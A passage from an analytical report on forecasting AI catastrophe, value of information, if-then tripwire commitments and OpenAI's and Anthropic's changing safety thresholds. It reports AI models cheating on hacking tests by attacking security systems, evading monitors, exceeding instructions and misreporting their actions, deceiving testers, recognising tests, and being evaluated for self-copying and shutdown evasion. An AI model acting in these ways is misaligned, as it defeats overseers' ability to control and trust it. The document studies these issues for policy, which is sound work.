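Alice's crux scores 0.0045, using base-10 logarithms. This score means little alone, so the researchers compared it with that of a perfect crux, which would let her know for certain whether the catastrophe was going to happen. A perfect crux would score 0.217, so hers has about 2% of the maximum value.

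The logarithms give more weight to larger proportional changes. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted a change from 0.1% to 0.2% to count for more than one from 15% to 18%, because many of the sceptics' estimates were tiny.

A crux scores zero if neither answer would change the estimate. In the institute's published data, *adversarial-collab*, a sceptic with the alias Eve gave a 15% chance that AI would be behind most of the costliest cyber attacks and that a cyber attack would kill or injure at least 100 people by 2030. She put the risk of catastrophe at 3% whether or not this happened, so she would learn nothing about that risk by watching for it.

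The table shows how the median member of each group scored some of the questions, as a share of the maximum.

| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Does the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by AI reach 5%? | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Do three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 0% | 2.43% |
| Do evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 0.90% | 1.35% |
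| Do two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year? | 0.00% | 2.04% |
| Do top superforecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction by 2100? | 0.45% | 0% |
| Does US economic growth average at least 4% a year? | 0% | 0% |

Each group's best crux was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The participants probably treated such a change as a sign of convincing new evidence, not as a reason in itself. This crux is of limited use to a government, which would still have to find out what the evidence was.

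Some popular indicators scored zero for value of information. The median member of each group expected to learn nothing from faster economic growth, and the median sceptic expected to learn nothing from an AI system solving one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI's recent successes with such problems may therefore do little to settle this dispute.

The scores are low partly for a mathematical reason. If someone puts a risk at 0.1%, the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely they think each one is, should also be 0.1%. They therefore cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will soon put the risk above 1%. More generally, someone who is confident now must expect most evidence to change their estimate very little.

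### The best shared crux

The crux that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models had dangerous autonomous abilities. The models would have to be able to devise effective ways to copy themselves without human help, acquire the resources they need, and avoid being switched off when running "in the wild".

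Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every worried participant, which made 121 pairs, and calculated how much each crux should reduce each pair's disagreement. For this crux, the middle pair had the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
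| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake put the chance of a "yes" at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%. The researchers combined these into an estimate of about 22%. Weighting the gaps after a "yes" and after a "no" by the chance of each answer gives an expected gap of about 21.7 percentage points, one point smaller than before. On the study's logarithmic measure of disagreement, the reduction is 5.35%.

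So the best shared crux was expected to close about a twentieth of the gap, mainly by reassuring Yael if evaluators don't find these abilities rather than by alarming Blake if they do. If evaluators do find them, the two will be further apart than when they started. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake to that finding, raising their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but saw only a 1% chance of it.

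In late 2026 the question is still open, but a "yes" looks much more likely than 1%. The skills that OpenAI's agents showed in the summer's incidents would help an AI system acquire resources and avoid being switched off. But a "yes" also requires a model that can plan its own replication and keep running when people try to stop it. A testing organisation would have to conclude that models had all three abilities in realistic conditions.

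A formal "yes" might not convince every sceptic either. One sceptic, alias James, objected that the three abilities might be present only very weakly, that the answer could be "yes" without an AI system harming anyone, and that the finding would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

### Later searches for better cruxes

In another of the institute's studies, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimates of extinction by AI. They turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions, which eight superforecasters answered. They then compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public forecasting platforms.

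Nine of the 13 questions from the interviews scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions that would be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best interview question had 6.34% of the maximum value of information, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

These scores look better than those from the adversarial collaboration, but they are averages over eight people, so one person with a strong reaction can raise them a lot. The top question, whether by 2050 AI will have caused deaths on a large scale without an effective response, is also a poor warning sign because a "yes" would come only after a disaster.

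The runner-up, with 3.55%, will be resolved by 2030 and is more useful. The question is whether AI systems will have seriously restricted people's lives in some country, for example by keeping at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election or by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. This would still be a serious harm, but a country could recover from it. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the most informative questions to public forecasting.

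Since 2025 the institute has run a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which it surveys repeatedly over three years. In the survey of May and June 2026, it asked about a catastrophe in which AI leads to the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts' answers depended heavily on how fast AI advances by 2030:

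| Median expert estimate of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The pace of progress could therefore be a strong crux, at least for experts. Suppose an expert holds both estimates for 2100 and thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance and slow progress 80%. Their current estimate is 3.6%, and learning which pace will occur has about 7.5% of the maximum value on the 2023 study's scale, three times the score of the worried group's best crux.

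The 20% is invented, and a better figure is hard to get from the panel. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its first report on the panel because it had presented people's forecasts of what the panel would later say as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. The "rapid" scenario is also extreme, since it involves AI that can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The dangerous systems might already exist by the time anyone could confirm that the scenario had come true.

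### What an observation is worth to a decision

All these scores measure how far a belief would move. A government deciding what to monitor needs to know something else, which is whether it would act differently. Decision theorists define the value of information accordingly:

value of watching = expected result of choosing after the observation − expected result of choosing now

The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example of a good crux for a sceptic who puts the risk at 1%. The crux has a 20% chance of coming true. If it does, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.37%. Otherwise, the estimate falls to 0.41%.

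Now suppose that the catastrophe would cost 100 units and that the sceptic can prevent it completely for 2 units. The expected loss is about 1 unit, so without further evidence it is better to do nothing. If the sceptic can watch first and the crux comes true, the expected loss rises to 3.37 units. Paying 2 to avoid it then saves 1.37. If the crux does not come true, the expected loss is only 0.41 and the sceptic still does nothing. The chance to watch is therefore worth:

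0.2 × (3.37 − 2) = 0.274 units

If one unit is £1 billion, the sceptic should pay up to £274 million for the answer.

The result depends on the price of prevention:

| Cost of prevention | Best choice now | If the crux comes true | If it does not | Value of watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Prevent | Prevent | Prevent | 0 |
| 0.5 | Prevent | Prevent | Do nothing | 0.072 |
| 2 | Do nothing | Prevent | Do nothing | 0.274 |
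| 3 | Do nothing | Prevent | Do nothing | 0.074 |
| 5 | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing | 0 |

If prevention costs 5 units, it is not justified even after bad news, and if it costs 0.3, it is justified even after good news. Watching has no value in either case, although the crux is as informative as before. Watching is most valuable when prevention costs about 1 unit, because the sceptic is then undecided. At a cost of 0.5, watching is worthwhile for a different reason: it may show that a precaution is unnecessary.

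The study gives a matching example of a worried participant, whose estimate of 25% would later change to either 6.2% or 29.7%. If prevention costs 2 units, this person should pay for it at once, because both later estimates justify the cost. Of the two, only the sceptic, who thinks the risk is 25 times smaller, has a reason to keep monitoring. A real participant in the sceptical group made the related point that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same policy as a 25% chance.

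### When to stop monitoring

The definition gives a principled rule for dismissing a scenario. Monitoring should stop when no observation that could change the decision in time would be worth the resources it requires.

Under this rule, a planner can stop monitoring a scenario without dismissing it. When prevention costs 0.3, they stop because they have already decided to pay for protection. They dismiss the scenario only when no available evidence could make protection worth buying, as at a cost of 5.

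The rule also handles the case that a de minimis threshold got wrong, in which a catastrophe can happen only after a warning sign that has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing. If the catastrophe would cost £500 billion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening once the sign has appeared, the expected loss at that point is £50 million. If spending £10 million then would prevent it, watching for the sign is worth 1/100 × (£50 million − £10 million), or £400,000. A monitoring programme costing less than that would be worth funding, even though the scenario falls below the threshold.

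Conversely, a scenario can be quite likely and still not be worth monitoring if nothing can be done about it or the government will prepare for it anyway.

This rule gives no reason to monitor Pascal's mugger, because the victim has no test that could reveal magical powers before handing over the wallet. Whether to hand it over is a question about preparation, which the rule does not cover.

Anyone who dismisses a scenario this way should record why, because the reason shows what would justify reconsidering it. If prevention was too expensive at 5 units, a new method that costs 2 should reopen the case. If no test could detect the danger, a new test that detects it should also reopen the case. A periodic review of the whole list can catch these changes without a monitoring programme for each scenario.

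A planner who cannot think of a useful observation may have missed one, just as RAND may have missed a route to extinction. The remedy is similar too. Before dismissing the scenario, the planner can ask people who take it seriously what they would look for.

### Invented probabilities and late warnings

The calculation needs several probabilities that nobody can check. With prevention at 2 units, watching is worth nothing if the crux would raise the sceptic's estimate to only 1.9%, 0.274 if it would raise it to 3.37%, and 0.95 if it would raise it to 6.74%. Few people could say with confidence which of these estimates they would reach.

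The 2023 study shows how unstable such answers are. One question concerned two AI disasters by 2030, the first causing at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage and the second at least ten times as much of either. The worried participants' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. The 17% figure is lower than their estimate without any disaster. Individual answers after an hour ranged from 6% to 90%.

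People may also misjudge what would change their minds. The worried participants often expected new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates during the study because policymakers were paying more attention. With only 11 people in each group, much of the ranking of cruxes could also be due to chance.

Large harms make the problem worse. In the earlier example, a restriction on AI costs £20 trillion and cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth. At the sceptic's 1%, it would save £16 trillion, which is less than it costs. If the crux came true, it would save £54 trillion. Watching for the crux is then worth 0.2 × (£54 trillion − £20 trillion), or about £6.8 trillion, which is more than any government could spend on it. The figure is this large because the assumed harm is so large, and an advocate could raise it further by assuming a larger harm.

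A planner can't remove this guesswork but can limit its influence. Monitoring a scenario usually takes far fewer resources than preparing for it, so a reasonable policy is to dismiss a scenario only if monitoring it would have too little value under every set of estimates that informed people hold. Someone advocating monitoring for an imaginary harm would still have to name an observation that could change the decision, which is harder than giving a higher estimate.

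Warnings can also come too late, or not at all. Suppose that the crux is true in 20% of cases, but testers find out in time in only half of them. With prevention at 2 units, the value of watching falls by half, to 0.137. With prevention at 0.5 units, it falls to zero, because watching would help only if an all-clear let the sceptic skip the precaution. Testers who find nothing may have missed something, so the expected loss is still 0.74 units, more than the 0.5 units for prevention. An unreliable test can therefore justify taking a precaution but may not justify dropping one, which matters when AI models can recognise tests.

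The evidence that sceptics find convincing is especially likely to come late. The sceptics in the 2023 study gave little weight to theoretical arguments and wanted to see real dangers. Their median estimate would have risen from 0.1% to 1.3% after the pair of growing disasters, one of the largest changes they expected from any event. Smaller harms may provide earlier evidence. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

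How late an answer can arrive and still be useful also depends on when AI becomes the main force shaping the future. If that happens in 2045, an answer in 2030 leaves fifteen years to act, while an answer in 2050 is useless. If it happens in 2450, either date is early enough. Governments can make late warnings more useful by deciding in advance how to respond to them, as AI companies do when they tie commitments to test results.

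### Competing scenarios and divided advisers

Even if watching a scenario is worth more than it costs, a government may have better uses for the same money and staff. Suppose it has £10 million for monitoring. Watching scenario A costs £10 million and is worth £30 million, while watching either B or C costs £5 million and is worth £20 million. The government should watch B and C, which are worth £40 million together, even though A is worth more than either one alone. Whether a scenario is affordable to watch therefore depends on what else the money and attention could achieve.

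Some observations provide evidence about several scenarios at once. For example, tests of whether AI models can copy themselves and evade shutdown are relevant to theft of a model, accidental escape and deliberate resistance to control. A planner who considered each scenario separately would undervalue these tests, which can be worth running even if no single scenario would justify the cost.

Deciding whose evidence to look for is harder. The two groups in the 2023 study had no top cruxes in common, and some evidence would widen their disagreement. If the named AI safety researchers became much less worried, the worried group would be greatly reassured, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates. Most likely, though, the researchers would not become less worried. The worried group would then raise their estimates slightly and the sceptics would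 not change theirs, so the expected effect of this crux was to widen the middle pair's disagreement by about 10%.

Evidence can bring advisers closer together without improving a decision. If each group's median answers on the METR question were one adviser's views, the sceptical adviser's estimate would be 0.1%, rising to 1% if evaluators found the dangerous abilities. The worried adviser's would be 25%, falling to about 23% if they did not. With prevention at 2 units, the sceptical adviser would advise against it and the worried adviser would recommend it whatever the evaluators found, even though this question is the best shared crux.

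If the measure costs only 0.5 units, the worried adviser still wants to pay immediately, but the sceptic would now agree to pay if evaluators found the abilities. If the sceptic puts the chance of that at 1%, watching is worth 0.01 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.005 units, to them. If the incidents of summer 2026 raise their estimate to 20%, watching is worth 0.1 units. A minister who needs both advisers' support should therefore look for evidence that would change the mind of whoever is blocking the decision, and for measures cheap enough that such evidence could win that person's agreement.

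## If-then commitments and tripwires for AI capabilities

A minister whose advisers disagree about how likely a threat is can still ask them what should happen if a particular warning sign appears. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this approach in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank. He called the resulting promise an if-then commitment: if an AI model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if the safeguard isn't ready. He calls the capability that triggers the response a tripwire.

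Someone who expects the capability soon can support the commitment because it should bring safeguards soon, while someone who expects it in a century, or never, can support it because they expect to pay for little more than the tests. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion, and a model with the capability would otherwise have a 1% chance of causing £500 billion of damage, an expected loss of £5 billion. If the safeguard removes most of that risk, it is worth buying once the capability exists. Two people can agree on this even if one thinks the capability has a 90% chance of appearing and the other thinks it has a 2% chance, which puts the second person's expected cost for the safeguard at only £20 million.

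People making an if-then commitment have to agree that the capability would be dangerous, and some sceptics don't. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, for example, proof that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown would hardly have changed the sceptic Blake's estimate of the risk. Someone with that view has little reason to promise an expensive response. If-then commitments therefore work best where people disagree about when a capability will arrive, as they do about AI that can help to make weapons, and less well where they disagree about what would happen once it arrived.

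### One commitment from start to finish

Karnofsky's main example is an AI model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so that many more people could make them. The tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

A developer whose model has this ability may release it only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined person from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can get around this with "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that lead a model to break its rules. Anyone who has the weights can undo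 the refusal training altogether.

If the developer can't meet both conditions, it should not release the model or even keep a copy. Good safeguards take a long time to build, so the developer would probably have to pause development as soon as its models came near the tripwire.

In the most informative test, testers would give people with no relevant training some money, basic equipment and the AI model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody could responsibly run that experiment. Researchers can replace the weapon with a harmless task of similar difficulty, but such trials are slow and expensive. They can also ask a human expert to play the part of a future model and answer novices' questions in an online chat. This shows where novices get stuck, and their questions can be used in cheaper automated tests. In 2024 most testers used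 the cheapest method, asking a model questions about chemistry and biology.

A model that does badly on such questions would make a poor adviser, so a low score is reassuring. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because answering questions is far easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work. Scores can also be too low if testers fail to draw out a model's best performance, or too high if the model has memorised answers from its training data. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, with action taken when tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire instead of after proof that it has crossed it.

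The safeguards need testing too. A "red team" tries to extract dangerous advice from the protected model, and the developer treats the safeguards as sufficient only if the team fails.

### Choosing the tripwires

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six abilities as tripwires:

- advising a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon
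- helping a moderately resourced state programme to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion much more effective per dollar, for example at changing votes
- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable, previously unknown software flaws
- automating AI research, or dramatically speeding it up.

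He chose them by five criteria. There must be a plausible account of how the capability could lead to harm, and the capability must have some chance of emerging fairly soon. The potential damage must be very high, by which he means a non-trivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. Reducing the risk must require difficult safeguards, because developers can adopt easy ones straight away. The description of the capability must be specific enough to guide the design of a test.

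These criteria also rule scenarios out. AI that helps with fraud does not qualify if banks would notice the early cases and improve their defences before losses became enormous. Karnofsky mostly considers abilities that some human experts already have and that a remote worker could use, which excludes AI systems with arbitrary powers. This restriction makes the list testable, but it would not satisfy critics of RAND who fear methods that no human has thought of.

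Karnofsky treats protection against "rogue" AI as one of the difficult safeguards a tripwire might require, and says nobody yet knows how to provide it reliably. Loss of control is not one of his six tripwires. He calls his proposal a sketch and acknowledges that nobody had published an in-depth analysis of the danger behind any of the six.

To make the tripwires less vague, he pairs them with "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that people could in principle run within about a year. For the weapons tripwire, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to cause a real catastrophe, but no practical test could show this, so developers should assume there is a strong possibility that it has the capability. A limit eval also helps people design cheaper tests, since a model that cannot do one necessary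 part of the task would fail the whole task.

### When a tripwire protects people

A tripwire prevents harm only if the sign appears before the harm, the test detects the sign, and the developer finishes its response in time. Suppose that the sign comes first in 80% of cases, that the test detects 70% of those signs, and that the response is ready in time for half of the signs detected:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28

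With these invented figures, the tripwire would protect people in only 28% of cases, even though each part works at least half the time. A perfect test would raise that to 40%. Keeping the imperfect test but having the response ready 90% of the time would raise it to about 50%.

In the weapons example, the warning sign should appear before the harm, because a model has to be able to give the advice before anyone can use it. A tripwire would work less well for the gradual erosion of human agency that RAND's researchers describe, since it might not involve any single dangerous ability.

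Detection is harder than Karnofsky's buffer might suggest. Anthropic (2026) found its own capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer use them to argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. AI models may also perform differently during tests.

The response is probably the weakest part of an if-then commitment for AI. A developer can make up for an uncertain test by acting early, but that does not help if nobody knows how to build the safeguard. A RAND report on protecting model weights, cited by Anthropic, described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The response also depends on a company being willing to delay a valuable product while its rivals continue. If the company abandons the commitment when the delay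 is due, the result is the same as if the safeguard had come too late.

### What happened when companies reached the lines

Anthropic and OpenAI both acted on biological tripwires in 2025. In May, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards called ASL-3, which include software that screens users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. It did this without being certain that its models had crossed the line, and a buffer requires this kind of early action. Anthropic says that it developed better screening because of the policy, and that the cost was reasonable.

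OpenAI warned in June that its models were approaching its "high" level for biology. In July it released ChatGPT Agent, which reached that level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. OpenAI requires stronger security and safeguards against misuse at this level.

The same happened with cyber attacks, where the warning signs came quickly. Axios reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and a later model scored 76% in November. In December OpenAI announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach the "high" level for cybersecurity. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as "high".

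OpenAI's top level is "critical". A model reaches it for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached this level. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

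By then OpenAI was also responding to the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved a different model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer and restarted on 28 August.

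In further testing by OpenAI, Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. It might have seen some of the answers in training, so the testers built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process. OpenAI confirmed the "critical" rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

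OpenAI released Astra two days later, limiting access to its most advanced cyber abilities. The safeguards had improved. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks, where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors, which are one of the safeguards, when researchers told it to.

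OpenAI released the model to customers 27 days after the announcement, having judged the safeguards sufficient. Inside the company, though, Astra had these abilities before all the protections were in place. The summer's break-ins happened during training and testing, and a tripwire that OpenAI checks only before release would miss this kind of harm, so the company now requires evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

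Later that month OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal tests, according to a Reuters story in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The tests showed that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

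This decision concerned how the model behaved, not what it could do, so it was not a capability tripwire in Karnofsky's sense. It is still the clearest case here of a company giving up a planned product because of a test result. OpenAI set the standard and judged the result itself, so we can learn little from this case about what would happen if its managers and safety staff disagreed.

### Lines that moved

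OpenAI changed what its risk levels required shortly before its models reached them. Under its 2023 rules, it could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025, three months before it released ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI replaced the fixed limit on releases with a promise to build safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. According to Fortune (2025), the update also left room to release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

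*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted at the time that the new rules did not yet set out how OpenAI would respond to a "critical" model. OpenAI therefore had a threshold but no complete plan for what to do if a model reached it, and it worked out much of the plan in August 2026, when it already had the model. It then announced that it would revise the framework again, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

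Astra's release might have been allowed under the 2023 rules, because its "critical" rating describes its abilities before safeguards. But OpenAI would have had to argue that the safeguards lowered the risk by two levels, from "critical" to "medium". Now it only has to argue that the safeguards are sufficient, which is harder for an outsider to check.

Anthropic has changed its tripwires more often and documented the changes in more detail. The table lists the main changes, taken from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the company's explanation of the policy's February 2026 rewrite.

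| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to replicate and adapt autonomously leads to more testing, not automatically to stricter safeguards | The level first chosen did not justify those safeguards |
| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define the next level's tests by the time it builds models at the current level | Capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
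| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main danger |
| February 2026 | The company no longer implies that it will pause whenever it cannot keep risks acceptable | Pausing alone could let less careful rivals set the pace |
| July 2026 | AI research does not cross its threshold if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes | The threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement |

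The May 2025 change came in the same month that Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards. The change was small and had a sensible explanation, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company corrected the standard or lowered it to one it could meet.

The clearest case of a threshold changing as models approached it is Anthropic's threshold for AI research. Under the company's old policy, a model would cross it by being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like, and two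 weeks later it removed the threshold.

Anthropic kept a much higher threshold in its place. In the July version, a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain from more computing power and better methods, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

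Anthropic had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the nearer threshold, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. The rewritten policy requires broader risk reports every three to six months. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, an outside review of the first of these broader reports, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. This criticism of Anthropic's argument does not show that the risk was high.

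The change to the pause commitment matters more. In the current policy, Anthropic promises to delay a model that crosses the AI research threshold in two situations: when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, and when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. If a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic does not promise to delay, though it remains free to do so. The new policy therefore gives the least assurance in a close race, which is the situation people most feared when they first proposed such commitments.

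In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund give the case for and against this change. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, because admitting it would be so burdensome. On balance, they prefer an honest but weaker promise to one that the company would not keep.

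Many outsiders see version 3 of Anthropic's policy as a broken promise, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some conclude that no AI company's safety commitments are worth much. Both views count against the original proposal. An if-then commitment was supposed to settle the response before the capability arrived, so that nobody would have to argue about it under commercial pressure. If the developer can rewrite the response once the capability arrives, the commitment only postpones that argument.

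In February, Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons and references to cyber operations from the policy, without explaining why. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have concluded these risks were unlikely to be catastrophic. When OpenAI gave a model its highest rating for cyber capability six months later, outsiders had no stated reason for the removals that they could re-examine.

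### Signs that people have come to accept

Some critics think the problem is older than these revisions. Suppose someone had written a commitment in 2020 to stop AI development if a model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Researchers have since seen models do both, and development has continued. The critics therefore propose "retroactive if-then commitments", under which companies would work out what they would have promised a few years ago and do that now. They add that doubt about whether a model has crossed one of those lines does not excuse companies from acting, because a system that may be dangerous already calls for caution.

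The usual reply is that early tripwires were badly specified. Anthropic set its first threshold for models that could survive and copy themselves partly as a placeholder, while it was still working out what the threats were. It later decided that this ability, at the chosen level, did not call for stricter safeguards. Deception alone would also fail Karnofsky's criteria. A weak model that lies to its testers can do little damage, and stopping all AI development because of it would have given up large benefits to prevent a small harm.

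This reply works for only some of the thresholds. When Anthropic downgraded the self-copying threshold, it argued that the ability was less dangerous than it had assumed, which is a good reason to change a threshold. Its reasons for the February 2026 rewrite were mostly that capabilities were hard to measure and that strong safeguards were hard for one company to provide. Those difficulties are real, but they don't make an AI system that can do a researcher's job any safer. The critics are also right that people adjust to what they see every day, and a developer has a financial interest in adjusting quickly.

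One weakness of retroactive commitments is that anyone can now invent the promise they wish people had made in 2020. A better protection is for developers to write down, with each new tripwire, what evidence would justify moving it. If a developer later moves the tripwire for some other reason, outsiders can see that the developer has softened the commitment.

Some changes have made the rules stricter. Anthropic added thresholds for AI research in 2024, for help to state weapons programmes in 2025, and for the risk that AI systems could sabotage important work in 2026. OpenAI extended its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in. But new tripwires are not evidence that companies are becoming more careful if companies add them only for distant capabilities while removing only those for capabilities that are close.

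### What the tests cost

A sceptic agrees to an if-then commitment on the understanding that it will require few resources unless the capability appears, so the resources needed for testing matter. Most of the available evidence on these covers time and computing power rather than money.

Anthropic at first planned to repeat its full set of tests every three months. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months, because frequent testing took time its teams could have spent testing more thoroughly or improving their methods. The company had completed its latest round three days late, and some of the tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. Testing less often leaves more time to find abilities a model already has, but makes it easier to miss a sudden advance.

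Realistic trials take much longer. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory study of biological risk, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

The cost of continuous monitoring is clearer. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models during training, testing and internal use takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A company that spent £100 million on running those models would spend about £20 million more on monitoring them. This monitoring is partly a safeguard and partly a test, since it can stop a dangerous action as well as reveal one. OpenAI also says that its new security rules caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but these came from the response itself, not from finding out whether one was needed.

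The cheap tests stop being useful first. In 2024, a poor score on a set of biology questions was enough to show that a model was far from the tripwire. Models that pass those questions need laboratory trials or something close to a limit eval, so monitoring costs more as the capability gets closer, even for a sceptic who thinks it will never arrive.

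## OpenAI's list of tracked risks and the list that regulation requires

Realistic tests of dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive, so an AI company has to choose the few it can test for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, gives its rule for choosing. OpenAI published this version in April 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that it was the first revision since December 2023.

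OpenAI's framework sorts capabilities into three groups. OpenAI tests major new models for the "tracked categories", and it must have safeguards ready before it releases a model that reaches a set level in one of them. "Research categories" are capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't qualify for tracking. OpenAI studies these and works on ways to measure them. The third group is everything outside the framework, though another company policy may cover it. The research categories are closer to a list of risks to monitor than the tracked categories are, because tracking also involves preparing for the risk.

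The tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means AI speeding up AI research.

### The five tests

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates passes all five of these tests, which draw partly on a similar policy at Meta:

| Test | What has to be true | A risk that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can describe a causal pathway from the AI capability to severe harm | A fear that AI will do damage in some unspecified way |
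| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm | An ability that testers could check only with secret information |
| Severe | The harm could be thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | A fraud that costs $10 million |
| Net new | Without advanced AI, the same people could not do the same harm as cheaply or on the same scale | Advice that a search engine already gave in 2021 |
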